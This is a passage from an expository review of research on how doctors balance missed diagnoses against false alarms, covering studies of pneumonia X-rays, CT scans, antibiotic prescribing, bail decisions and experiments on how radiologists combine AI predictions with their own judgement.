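Feng and colleagues reported these rates to find out whether doctors weighed false alarms against missed cases differently when they judged one partner to be high-risk than when they judged both to be. Because the rates were similar, they concluded that the doctors probably did not. Feng and colleagues did not test whether the doctors were trying to predict abnormal births. Even without the husband-only flags, the true positive rate is about 17% and the false positive rate is about 15%, which is still close to chance.

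Another result suggests that inconsistency is only part of the problem. If doctors ranked couples correctly by risk but varied their thresholds at random, a model trained to predict the doctors' flags would average out the variation and rank couples correctly too. Feng and colleagues built such a model from the Chinese records, and it did no better than the doctors' average. The doctors therefore seem either to have misjudged the risk of abnormal birth or to have been assessing something else.

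A doctor's threshold might also depend on the couple. Feng and colleagues suggest that doctors may hesitate to grade an older couple as high-risk, out of sympathy for their wish to have a child, but their main analysis assumes that this does not happen. They found no strong evidence that doctors who flagged more people saw riskier couples. That makes comparisons between doctors fairer, but it cannot show that each doctor applied the same threshold to every couple.

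### Advice that may have changed the outcome

The checkups are meant to prevent abnormal births. Clinicians use the risk evaluation to decide on health education, treatment, closer supervision during pregnancy or referral to a larger hospital (Xu, Li and Zhou, 2022, *Nationwide-free preconception care strategy*). If that care prevents an abnormal birth, the correct warning that prompted it can be counted as a false alarm, as in the bedside studies.

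No one knows how often such help prevented an abnormal birth. Xu and colleagues cite two Chinese studies in which women aged 35 or over had fewer premature births and fewer babies of low birth weight when they received care both before and during pregnancy. They also note that a recent study found birth defects in 2.5% of births, compared with an earlier national figure of 5.6%, but say more research is needed to show how much preconception care contributed to the difference.

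By a rough calculation, the doctors' advice would have to have prevented more than half of the abnormal births among flagged couples for the doctors to match the stand-in curve. Among 10,000 couples, the 584 doctors flagged 116 who had an abnormal birth and missed 397. If advice had prevented half of the abnormal births among flagged couples, there would have been 232 without it. The doctors would then have a true positive rate of 37% and a false positive rate of 20%, which is much better than chance, but the stand-in curve has a true positive rate of about 44% at the same false positive rate.

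Prevention on that scale seems unlikely to have been limited to flagged couples, because Zhou and colleagues report that every couple in the early years received advice based on their risk factors. Advice given to everyone would distort the comparison less. Still, a smaller effect could change the conclusion about doctors who are only just below the curve.

Feng and colleagues treat the recorded birth outcome as the truth and do not adjust for advice or treatment. This affects the model as well as the doctors, because the model was trained on pregnancies that the doctors had already influenced. If treatment usually prevents harm from a certain condition, that condition will look safe in the records, and the model may not flag couples who need the treatment. Testing the model on held-out couples cannot reveal this mistake, because their doctors had advised them too.

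## Comparisons between doctors: separating skill from thresholds

The study of Chinese pre-pregnancy checkups compared each doctor with a machine, but researchers can also compare doctors with one another. If two doctors see similar patients and one diagnoses a disease more often, that doctor may have a lower threshold, or may be worse at telling ill patients from healthy ones. Economists call this ability diagnostic skill, and it is close to what the AUC measures. The number of cases each doctor misses helps show which explanation is right.

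### What missed cases reveal

Suppose two radiologists each read chest X-rays from 1,000 similar patients. Radiologist A diagnoses pneumonia in 90 patients and misses 5 cases. Radiologist B diagnoses it in 120 and misses 15.

If B ranked patients exactly as A does and only had a lower threshold, B would diagnose the same kinds of patients as A, plus 30 more. B would then miss no more cases than A, even if none of those 30 were real cases. The two radiologists would be at different points on the same ROC curve. But B misses ten more cases than A, so B must rank patients less accurately.

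As in a randomised trial, this works even if nobody knows how many of the patients had pneumonia. A missed ten fewer cases than B, so A must have correctly diagnosed about ten more. A also diagnosed 30 fewer people in total, and so raised about 40 fewer false alarms. Because A made fewer errors of both kinds, A is better however bad each kind of error is.

If doctors differ only in their thresholds, each additional diagnosis reduces the number of missed cases by between zero and one. If missed cases instead rise with diagnoses, the doctor who diagnoses more is less skilled. If they fall by more than one per additional diagnosis, that doctor is more skilled. Anything in between is consistent with equal skill but doesn't prove it. Two radiologists could differ this much by chance, so the method requires many doctors and many patients.

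### Chest X-rays for pneumonia

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, applied this reasoning to emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in 2022. The main analysis covers 4.66 million chest X-rays and 3,199 radiologists.

The researchers counted a case as missed if the patient left without a pneumonia diagnosis but returned and received one within ten days. Pneumonia suits this method because untreated patients soon develop clear symptoms. The researchers could not count false alarms directly, because diagnosed patients get antibiotics and it is then often impossible to tell whether they had pneumonia. The count of missed cases also includes some patients who developed pneumonia only after the X-ray. The researchers estimated how many and adjusted for them. This adjustment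 does not change whether missed cases rise or fall with diagnoses.

The comparison also requires radiologists to have similar patients. A department usually sends each X-ray to the next available radiologist, so who reads it depends mainly on the time and place. Economists call this quasi-random assignment because it isn't truly random but should distribute patients much as random assignment would, once researchers adjust for the hour, weekday, month and hospital. Patients' recorded characteristics strongly predicted who received a diagnosis but only very weakly predicted which radiologist read the X-ray.

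Radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia had patients with a slightly higher predicted chance of a missed case. Chan and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis in the 44 of 104 sites where patients' ages did not differ significantly between radiologists. At these sites, most of the imbalance in other patient characteristics also disappeared.

For every 100 additional patients a radiologist diagnosed with pneumonia, about 29 more went home with the disease undiagnosed (standard error 3). In the 44 better-matched sites, the figure was 34 (standard error 6). The researchers tried 1,024 combinations of adjustments for patients' characteristics, and none brought the figure close to zero. If the radiologists had differed only in their thresholds, the figure would have been zero or negative, so they must have differed in skill.

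A researcher who assumed that radiologists differed only in their thresholds would wrongly conclude that diagnosing pneumonia, and so prescribing antibiotics, makes patients more likely to return with pneumonia. Other natural experiments could have a similar problem. For example, the heart attack study's comparison of high- and low-testing shifts could be misleading if the staff who tested more also differed in skill from those who tested less.

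### Why less skilled radiologists diagnose more

To measure skill and thresholds separately, the researchers had to assume more about how radiologists decide. In their model, each patient has an underlying condition, *v*, and has pneumonia if *v* is above a certain level. The radiologist sees only a noisy signal of *v*. Skill is the correlation between the signal and *v*, so a radiologist with a skill of 1 would make no mistakes. A radiologist who regards a missed case as β times as bad as a false alarm diagnoses pneumonia when the risk is above 1/(1 + β).

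Radiologists' average skill was 0.85, ranging from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. The average β was 6.7, which implies a threshold of 13%. Between the 10th and 90th percentiles, β ranged from 5.6 to 7.9, so most thresholds were between about 11% and 15%.

With a threshold this low, uncertainty leads to more diagnoses. Suppose 100 patients have a faint shadow on the X-ray and 20 of them have pneumonia. A radiologist who cannot tell which patients have it gives each a risk of 20%, above the 13% threshold, and diagnoses all 100. A colleague with the same threshold who can tell diagnoses only those 20.

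If all radiologists had average skill, the variation in their diagnosis rates would fall by 39% and the variation in their miss rates by 78%. If they all had the same β instead, the variation in diagnosis rates would fall by 29%, with no significant effect on miss rates. (The percentages need not add up to 100, because each describes a separate simulation.)

Chan and colleagues used the model to compare uniform guidelines with improvements in skill. The table gives the errors for every 100 patients who have pneumonia. The last column shows the share of the total harm from errors that each policy would remove, assuming a missed case is as harmful as 6.71 false alarms.

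| Policy | Missed cases | False alarms | Harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 19.4 | 127 | 0% |
| Everyone diagnoses the same share of patients | 20.0 | 123 | −0.3% |
| Everyone uses the same risk threshold | 19.2 | 127 | 0.4% |
| Least skilled quarter raised to the 25th percentile | 17.5 | 124 | 6% |
| Less skilled half raised to the median | 15.3 | 117 | 14% |
| Two radiologists combine their readings | 10.8 | 95 | 35% |

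A rule that all radiologists must diagnose the same share of patients is estimated to do slightly more harm than current practice, because less skilled ones would miss more cases. This difference is too small to distinguish from zero, so the evidence shows that the rule would achieve little but does not show that it would be dangerous. Improving skill helps much more in the simulation, but the researchers assumed the improvement and did not test whether training could produce it or what it would cost. They also describe the gain from combining two readings as an upper limit, because radiologists in the same hospital may make the same mistakes.

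SIEPR's *Missed diagnoses*, an account of the study from the Stanford institute where two of the researchers work, says the study shows the importance of training. The characteristics of more skilled radiologists offer some hints about what training might involve. They were older, and chest X-rays made up more of their work. They also spent longer on their reports but wrote shorter ones. Medical school rank had little to do with skill.

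The finding that missed cases rise with diagnoses is more secure than the percentages, which depend on the model. For 597 of the radiologists, the raw data implied a true positive rate above 100%, which the researchers had to cap when they plotted it. The model assumes that radiologists know how common pneumonia is and how accurate they are, which would make their risk judgements calibrated. An overconfident radiologist would appear to have a different β. Although the study can separate skill from thresholds, it therefore can't distinguish a different threshold from miscalibrated risk judgements.

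### CT scans for pulmonary embolism

In *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* (2016), Abaluck, Agha and colleagues estimated doctors' thresholds without quasi-random assignment. They studied pulmonary embolism, in which a clot blocks an artery in the lung. It can be fatal, and its main symptoms, such as breathlessness and chest pain, are common in other conditions. The data cover 1.9 million emergency visits by Medicare patients from 2000 to 2009. Doctors ordered a CT scan in 3.8% of visits, and 6.9% of the scans were positive.

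The 10% of doctors who scanned least ordered scans for 1.7% of their patients, compared with 8.2% for the 10% who scanned most. Doctors who scanned more had a smaller share of positive scans, which suggests that they were scanning people at lower risk rather than seeing sicker patients.

To estimate each doctor's threshold, Abaluck and colleagues looked at the patients the doctor was barely willing to scan. If a doctor scans everyone whose risk is above 3%, about 3% of those who barely qualify should have a positive scan. They took these patients to be the tenth of scanned patients who had seemed least likely to get a scan, given their records and their doctor's habits. The average threshold was 5.6%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points between doctors.

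The model also allows doctors to give risk factors the wrong weight. Let *x* be the recorded risk factors, β their true weights and β′ the weights implied by doctors' decisions. (This β has nothing to do with the radiologists' β.) The chance that a scan is positive is then

τ + *x*(β − β′) + λ,

where τ is the doctor's threshold and λ grows with how likely the doctor was to scan the patient. If doctors weighed everything correctly, the middle term would be zero, and two patients whom the same doctor was equally likely to scan would be equally likely to have a positive result. Any remaining difference linked to a risk factor shows that doctors gave it too much or too little weight.

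The pattern is visible in the raw figures. The table compares patients who have each characteristic with those who don't.

| Characteristic | Scanned: with, without | Positive scans: with, without |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital visit in the past 30 days | 4.7%, 3.8% | 19.8%, 6.6% |
| Prostate cancer | 3.7%, 3.8% | 10.2%, 6.8% |
| Black | 3.1%, 3.9% | 8.5%, 6.8% |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 4.7%, 3.6% | 5.2%, 7.4% |

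Cancer is a well-known risk factor for clots and appears in a popular risk score, yet doctors scanned patients with prostate cancer no more often than other patients. They scanned patients with chronic lung disease more often, apparently because a flare-up resembles an embolism. As in the heart attack study, doctors seem to have paid more attention to symptoms than to the patient's history.

The researchers estimated the costs and benefits of scanning and concluded that 84% of doctors scanned too many patients. Ending this overuse would halve the number of scans and raise the net benefit of scanning by 60%. Choosing patients by the correct weights would raise the net benefit by more than 300%, mainly because doctors would find more embolisms. A campaign that only urged doctors to order fewer scans would miss most of this gain.

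The thresholds are harder to interpret. Abaluck and colleagues acknowledge that they too cannot tell whether a doctor has a low threshold or overestimates risk, either for all patients or for one group. For example, doctors may have scanned Black patients less often because they underestimated the risk or because they required a higher risk before ordering a scan.

A less skilled doctor could also appear to have a low threshold for scanning. Chan and colleagues point out that the CT study assumes all doctors are equally good at ranking patients. If they are not, less skilled doctors may scan more people and find fewer embolisms, as the less accurate radiologists did with pneumonia. Data on missed cases would help to settle the question, but the CT study's researchers had no measure of embolisms in patients who were not scanned. They tried a version of the model in which the quality of doctors'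 private information varied, and report that the results barely changed.

### Antibiotics before the laboratory result

In Denmark, a family doctor who suspects a urinary tract infection can send a urine sample to a hospital laboratory, but the result usually takes at least two days. The doctor has to decide before then whether to prescribe an antibiotic. Ribers and Ullrich (2020) studied these decisions in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill*. Because the laboratory tests every sample it receives, they knew which patients had a bacterial infection, whether or not the doctor had treated them, and could calculate each clinic's true and false positive rates directly.

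The analysis covered 42,480 samples from 194 clinics. A machine-learning model predicted the laboratory result from 1,215 items, including age, occupation, earlier prescriptions and the medical records of people in the same household. The model's AUC was 0.728.

The researchers model a doctor as receiving two noisy signals. One reflects the risk implied by the patient's record. The other reflects the patient's actual condition, which the doctor judges from symptoms, a dipstick test and sometimes a microscope. The researchers can separate the two in the data. Among patients with the same laboratory result, a doctor who prescribes more often as predicted risk rises is using information from the record. A doctor who prescribes more often to infected patients than to uninfected ones with the same predicted risk has private information.

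The model also includes what the doctor is trying to achieve. Let *y* be 1 if the infection is bacterial and *d* be 1 if the doctor prescribes. The doctor's payoff is

−*y*(1 − *d*) − β*d*.

Leaving a bacterial infection untreated until the result arrives counts as a harm of 1. Every prescription counts as a harm of β, even a correct one, because antibiotic use encourages resistant bacteria. The doctor therefore prescribes when the risk of a bacterial infection is above β, which is the threshold here.

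The average threshold was 56%, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points between clinics. This average is far above the radiologists' threshold of 13%, which makes sense because a doctor who waits can still treat the patient a few days later. The signal from the record was much noisier than the clinical signal, with average noise of 6.4 against 2.2 on a scale where the conditions of patients with identical records have a standard deviation of 1. More than a third of the clinics seemed not to use the record.

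This suggests that doctors and the model use different information, so Ribers and Ullrich simulated three ways to improve prescribing. In the first, doctors saw the model's prediction for each patient. In the second, a tax or a nudge raised every clinic's prescribing threshold by 12 percentage points. In the third, predicted risk determined the clearest decisions, with treatment delayed for patients at low risk and prescribed for all those at high risk. The researchers designed this third policy to keep the number of infections treated immediately the same as before.

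| Policy | All prescriptions | Infections treated at once | Unnecessary prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors see predictions | −25.4% | −13.1% | −44.5% |
| Higher thresholds | −25.4% | −20.4% | −33.1% |
| Machine takes some decisions | −10.0% | 0% | −25.2% |

The researchers chose an increase in thresholds that would cut prescriptions by as much as showing doctors the predictions would. Showing the predictions does less harm, because just under a third of the prescriptions withheld would have gone to infected patients, compared with about half under the higher thresholds.

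Automating some decisions produces a smaller reduction, but it is an improvement at any value of β because doctors treat as many infections with fewer antibiotics. Showing doctors the predictions is better only if antibiotic resistance matters enough to justify delaying treatment for some infected patients. The break-even value of β is just below the average clinic's threshold of 56%.

The simulation also assumes that doctors who see a prediction combine it perfectly with what they already know, which real doctors may not do. Surgeons who saw POTTER's predictions were still less accurate than POTTER alone, and doctors in the MARS-ED trial almost never changed their plans after seeing a risk score. The 25.4% reduction is therefore probably close to the most that predictions could achieve without a change in thresholds. Letting the machine decide the clearest cases spares doctors from interpreting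 a probability, but they still have to accept its decisions.

Selective labels are still a partial problem in the Danish design. The researchers knew the outcome whatever the doctor prescribed, but only for patients whose doctor had sent a sample. Doctors tend to do this when quick tests are inconclusive, so the results may not apply to more obvious cases. The machine's predictions could also be biased if doctors chose whom to test using facts missing from the record. The number of infections was consistent with the predictions in 160 of the 194 clinics, which suggests that the predictions were accurate on average but doesn't show that they were accurate for individual patients.

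### When thresholds can vary

All three studies restrict how thresholds can vary between patients. Ashesh Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, relaxed this restriction by testing whether any preferences, combined with accurate beliefs about risk, could explain a person's decisions. He applied the test to bail in New York City, where judges have to predict whether defendants will break the conditions of their release. The researcher first decides which characteristics may affect a judge's threshold, such as the type of charge, and which may affect only the risk. Among defendants with the same charge, a judge who predicts accurately should not release a group with a high rate of misconduct while detaining another group whose rate would have been lower. Nobody knows how detained defendants would have behaved, but cases are assigned to judges quasi-randomly,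 so the behaviour of similar defendants released by more lenient judges helps to limit the possibilities. By this test, at least 20% of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes, though this doesn't show how many doctors would fail. If every characteristic could affect the threshold, the test could never find a mistake, for the same reason that Feng and colleagues' doctor with perfect knowledge could appear to do worse than chance.

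### Which assumptions hold in screening

Each design replaces one kind of missing information with an assumption.

| | Chest X-rays | CT scans | Antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What allows for differences between doctors' patients | Quasi-random assignment | Results for patients who barely qualified for a scan | Predicted risk |
| Outcomes for patients the doctor did not flag | Return visits within ten days | Unknown | Laboratory results |
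| What may differ between doctors | Skill and threshold | Threshold | Use of the record, private information and threshold |

Quasi-random assignment is most plausible in screening programmes where radiologists take images from a shared queue. It is much less plausible when patients choose their doctor or live near a particular clinic, as many couples in the Chinese checkups probably did.

The assumption most likely to fail is that missed cases soon come to light. Missed pneumonia usually becomes obvious within days, but a cancer missed at screening may take years to cause symptoms, and by then it is hard to know whether it was visible on the original image. If the same share of every radiologist's missed cancers eventually appeared, researchers could still tell whether radiologists who diagnosed more cancers also missed more. But fast-growing cancers appear sooner, so the comparison would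 give little credit to a radiologist who was especially good at finding slow-growing ones.

Screening also involves fewer cases per doctor. If 5 in every 1,000 people screened have cancer, a radiologist who reads 5,000 people's images will see about 25 cancers. A radiologist who catches 80% will miss five on average, but the number will often be three or seven by chance. Researchers could still estimate how much skill varies across a large group of radiologists, but they could say little about most individuals.

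The Danish approach would avoid the wait for missed cases, but it needs a definitive test for everyone in the study, and screening programmes usually give that test only to people they have already flagged. The CT approach would be the easiest to apply because it needs results only for flagged patients, but it would also be the most likely to make a less skilled radiologist look like a cautious one.

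## Experiments that change what radiologists see

Medical records seldom show what a doctor knew when making a decision. Experimenters can control this by giving radiologists the same X-rays with and without other information. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, did so with 227 professional radiologists. The experiment tested whether radiologists have useful information that an AI system lacks, and how well they combine the AI's predictions with their own judgement.

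### Four versions of the same case

The cases were 324 past patients of Stanford's health system with possible chest disease. Radiologists saw each patient's X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history, with AI predictions, or with both, depending on the experimental condition. The history included vital signs, laboratory results and the ordering doctor's notes.

The AI system was CheXpert, a neural network trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It uses only the image to estimate the probability of each of a range of findings. Before starting, participants read about its accuracy and looked at 50 X-rays with its predictions. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity, in which part of the lung looks white because something other than air fills it, and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

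The researchers repeated cases in three ways:

- 159 radiologists read 60 patients' X-rays once each, 15 in each condition.
- 33 radiologists from a Vietnamese hospital group read 60 patients' X-rays in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients' X-rays without AI predictions, and then again with them.

If each radiologist reads an X-ray only once, memory can't affect the reading, but the experiment can't show how a prediction changes one radiologist's judgement of one patient. Having each radiologist read the X-ray in all four conditions can show this, provided that they forget the earlier predictions. They apparently did forget them, because later readings did not move towards predictions from earlier sessions. If radiologists always read the X-ray without the AI prediction first and then with it, memory isn't a problem, but a second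 look may change the reading by itself. The effect of AI predictions on accuracy did not differ significantly between these three versions of the experiment.

For each finding, radiologists gave the probability that it was present and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. With both answers, the researchers could tell whether an AI prediction had changed a radiologist's risk judgement or only the threshold, and could also estimate thresholds. The median radiologist treated a missed finding as about twice as bad as a false alarm, which implies a threshold of about one third. The middle half of the thresholds ran from about 21% to 56%, a much wider range than Chan and colleagues inferred for pneumonia. As in that study, miscalibrated risk judgements could account for some of the variation.

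The reference standard came from five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years' experience, who read every case with the clinical history. A finding counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. This avoids selective labels, because the experts judged every patient whether or not anyone had ordered further tests. But it measures agreement with experts rather than accuracy in detecting disease. Many of these findings have no definitive test.

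By this standard, about 15% of the findings were present, while the participants gave an average probability of 23%. So they seem to have overestimated risk, as clinicians did in most of the written-case and bedside studies. Rounding the experts' average to a yes or no may explain some of the gap.

### What helped and what did not

The AI had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the participants. A formula that combined its predictions with radiologists' unaided probabilities reached 0.88, so the radiologists' probabilities contained useful information that the AI's predictions did not.

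The main measure of error is the distance between a radiologist's stated probability and the experts' answer, which is either 0 or 1. A radiologist who gives 30% for a finding that the experts consider absent is off by 0.30. With the X-ray alone, the average error was 0.226. Clinical history reduced it by 0.009 (standard error 0.004), or 4%. AI predictions raised it by 0.003 (standard error 0.004), which is not significant. The confidence interval excludes an improvement of much more than 2%. Giving radiologists both had no significant extra effect.

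The radiologists took the AI into account. When they saw its predictions, their probabilities moved about 18% closer to the AI's, and they spent 4% longer on each case. Offering a random subset of participants a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

The average combines opposite effects. AI predictions below 20% improved the radiologists' readings, but predictions between roughly 20% and 60% worsened both their probability estimates and their follow-up decisions. Few X-rays had predictions above 80%, so the effect there is uncertain.

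Agarwal and colleagues also report that the AI improved the assessments of radiologists who were unsure and worsened those of radiologists who were confident that a finding was absent. This evidence is weaker because a radiologist who happens to give an unusually low probability on one reading will tend to give a higher one on the next, with or without AI. Grouping cases by the AI's prediction avoids this problem.

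The results also depend on who sets the standard. The researchers repeated the analysis with the experts' average probability left unrounded, and with standards based on the other participants' readings. The table gives the change in average error from adding each kind of information to the X-ray. Negative numbers are improvements, and all standard errors are 0.003 or 0.004.

| Reference standard | Clinical history | AI predictions |
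|---|---|---|
| Experts, rounded to yes or no | −0.009 | +0.003 |
| Experts' average probability | −0.007 | −0.006 |
| Other participants, with history | −0.014 | +0.008 |
| Other participants, X-ray only | +0.003 | +0.019 |

Reading the clinical history brings radiologists' judgements closer to those of people who have also read it, but not to those of people who have seen only the X-ray. Part of its benefit may therefore come from everyone reading the same notes in the same way. It seems more likely that the history also helps radiologists find disease, since a cough or fever bears on what a white patch means, but the experiment can't confirm this. The AI's lead is also less secure than it looks from the 78% figure, because it was more accurate than only 43% and 48% of radiologists when judged against the two standards based on other participants.

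### Two mistakes in using a prediction

To explain why accurate predictions did not help, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how a radiologist revises a risk after seeing the AI's prediction:

log-odds(revised risk) = *b* × log(*LR*) + *d* × log-odds(own risk).

*LR* is the likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction, and it works like the likelihood ratio of a mammogram result. A radiologist who combines the two sources correctly has *b* = *d* = 1 and uses the likelihood ratio for patients whose X-rays they would read in the same way. The ratio has to be restricted to these patients because the radiologist's assessment and the AI's prediction are based on the same image.

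Agarwal and colleagues describe two errors a radiologist can make. Automation neglect is giving the AI's prediction too little weight, so that *b* is smaller than *d*. Signal dependence neglect is treating the prediction as independent of the radiologist's own reading, which in effect counts the X-ray twice.

Suppose 10% of patients have an opacity. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the risk at 25%, which is right on average for shadows like this one. The AI gives half of the patients with such shadows a risk of 15% and the other half 35%. Suppose also that its predictions are accurate and already reflect everything the radiologist has noticed. The radiologist should then adopt the AI's figure for this patient, whether 15% or 35%.

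A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent compares it with the 10% risk of an average patient instead of their own estimate of 25%. A prediction of 15% then looks like evidence for an opacity, because it raises the odds from 1:9 (0.11) to 3:17 (0.18), a factor of about 1.6. Multiplying the radiologist's own odds of 1:3 by 1.6 raises their estimate from 25% to 35%, when the prediction should have lowered it to 15%.

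| Radiologist's estimate | AI predicts 15% | AI predicts 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 25% | 25% |
| Correct combination | 15% | 35% |
| Half the correct weight on the AI | 20% | 30% |
| AI treated as independent | 35% | 62% |
| Both mistakes, with the weights estimated below | 30% | 36% |

Giving the AI too little weight leaves the estimate between the radiologist's own figure and the correct one. If the revised estimate crosses the threshold for follow-up, the correct estimate must have crossed it too. At a threshold of one third, the radiologist who gives half weight fails to follow up patients with a 35% risk, but would have made the same mistake without the AI. Underweighting can therefore waste good advice but can't make a decision worse, whereas double counting can. With a prediction of 15%, double counting takes the estimate from 25% to 35%, and the radiologist follows up a patient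 whom they would otherwise have correctly left alone.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that underweighting the AI does no harm when radiologists give their own reading its full weight (*d* = 1). They also show that giving the AI too much weight can do harm. The version of the model with double counting fitted their data best, with *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88. Since *d* is not exactly 1, the proof applies only approximately.

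The pattern of errors fits this explanation. In 22.5% of readings, treating the AI as independent would move the radiologist in the wrong direction, and the AI's predictions raised the average error in those readings by 0.042. In another 52.4%, it would move them in the right direction but too far, and the error rose by 0.032. In the remaining 25.1%, it would not move them too far, and the error fell by 0.095.

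The evidence for underweighting is weaker than the evidence for double counting. After the researchers corrected the radiologists' unaided probabilities for miscalibration, the model with double counting still fitted best, but the weights were almost equal, at 0.60 and 0.64.

The AI's calibration is another possible explanation. Its predictions averaged about 31% among the patients whose cases radiologists read only once, roughly twice the share of findings that the experts considered present. A radiologist who accepted a prediction of 40% as accurate could therefore overstate the risk without counting any information twice. Agarwal and colleagues do not settle whether radiologists reason badly or misunderstand what the predictions mean.

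People may also follow a simpler rule than the equation. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 Americans for the probability that people in photographs were over 21, before and after showing them whether an AI system rated this as more likely than not. An equation of the same type captured 42% of the predictable variation in average responses, while a rule with one adjustable number captured 91%. Under that rule, people ignore advice that agrees with them and move part of the way towards 50% when it disagrees. The radiologists may have reasoned differently, though, because they saw percentages instead of only which answer was more likely.

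### Assigning cases to a person or to the AI

Showing radiologists the AI's prediction sometimes reduced their accuracy on average, which would not happen if they combined information correctly. Agarwal and colleagues therefore calculated whether a hospital would do better to use a radiologist alone, the AI alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction for each case. When the prediction was near zero, the AI alone was more accurate than a radiologist who saw it. Radiologists were also more accurate without the prediction when it was uncertain, so showing it to them was the best option in few cases.

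The calculation for airspace opacity assumes that a radiologist's reading costs $10 and the AI's costs nothing. If a missed opacity costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As that cost rises, the share of cases that should go to a radiologist grows to 51%, and in most of these the radiologist should not see the prediction. The most accurate division of cases would produce fewer errors than having radiologists read everything and would cost $4.90 less per patient. If radiologists combined the information correctly, it would be best to show them the prediction in many more cases. These results come directly from the experimental readings, so they hold even if the equation poorly describes how radiologists think.

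Nobody has run this system on live cases, and the calculation treats each finding separately. One X-ray can show several findings, so the AI saves a radiologist's time only if it can take over all of them. Radiologists might also read cases differently if they knew they were getting only the uncertain ones. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more flexible method that also chooses how to present the AI's output to the clinician and can adjust to a change in the cost of the clinician's time without retraining.

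The division of work would probably change with a better AI system. CheXpert dates from 2019 and used no clinical history, so a system that could read the notes would reduce the radiologists' advantage. The participants received no feedback on their readings, and with feedback they might have learned to use the predictions better. The cases were retrospective, so a careless reading could not harm a patient, but participants agreed with the experts about as often as the radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays. The patients all had suspected disease. In a screening programme, far more X-rays would be normal, and the AI might be confident about a larger share of them.

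### Other experiments on AI advice

A different measure of accuracy makes the AI look slightly more helpful in the same experiment. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) analysed all 15 findings for which the AI gave predictions, and counted a reading as correct if it was on the same side of 50% as the experts' average. Accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Less accurate radiologists gained more than others whose confidence matched their accuracy equally well. Radiologists whose confidence better matched their accuracy also gained more than equally accurate colleagues, perhaps because knowing how often they are wrong helps them judge when to defer to the AI.

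Experiments in which the advice was sometimes wrong also found both help and harm. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), clinicians' accuracy rose by 14.7 percentage points when the model was right and fell by 8.7 points when it was wrong. The model was right in about two-thirds of the 800 assessments, so accuracy rose by about 7 points on average. Clinicians were not good at telling right advice from wrong. When they disagreed with the model, they switched to its answer 39% of the time if it was right and 30% if it was wrong.

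Some clinicians give AI too much weight. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest. When a later suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainees in breast imaging chose the right management in 84% of cases when given correct risk estimates and in 67% when given deliberately wrong ones. Clinicians therefore don't always underweight AI, and whether they do probably depends on what they have seen the system do.

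Two experiments with pathologists found much larger benefits than Agarwal and colleagues did. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists reviewed the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. AI improved accuracy at every level of the model's confidence, including the lowest, and made a correct diagnosis worse in only 0.6% of observations. In *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026), pathologists without AI were wrong in 11.6% of readings of tissue frozen for rapid diagnosis. AI corrected most of these errors (8.7% of all readings) but introduced new ones in 2.1% of readings.

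In the breast study, pathologists gained more on the tasks where the AI was more accurate. This may explain much of the difference from the chest X-ray results. When an AI system is much better than the person using it, that person will benefit from its advice even if they use it poorly. CheXpert was only moderately better than a typical participant, so errors in using its predictions could cancel the gain. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review of 21 studies, also found that AI assistance improved readers' accuracy, particularly among the less experienced. However, 18 of the studies were retrospective, and none measured whether patients did better.

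Clinicians can also benefit from poor advice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, asked 228 American critical care doctors to choose fluids and drugs for patients in difficult written cases. An expert panel had rated every possible choice. Unaided doctors made the best choice 47% of the time. Doctors who saw a single AI recommendation did so 56% of the time, although the recommendation itself was the best choice only 32% of the time. When the recommendation was poor, many doctors chose a similar but better treatment.

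The difference between 56% and 47% was not statistically significant, and neither of the other two ways of presenting the advice helped. Doctors who saw a list of treatments to avoid did worst, at 43%. The X-ray experiment also found no clear average benefit. Here, though, the recommendation did no harm, whereas a hospital that had measured only the AI's accuracy would have expected it to.

These experiments last hours or weeks, but clinicians may change how they use a system over years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI tool for pulmonary embolism. At first they rejected the tool's finding on 30% of the scans it flagged, and by the second year they rejected it on 12%. Patients' death rate did not change. The radiologists may have learned when the tool was reliable, or they may have stopped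 checking it as carefully. Determining which would require an independent diagnosis for every scan.

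## Audits of model inputs: predictions that draw on clinicians' actions

A hospital record shows the patient's condition and what doctors and nurses did, and much of what they did reflects what they suspected. A model that uses the record may therefore be using their judgement.

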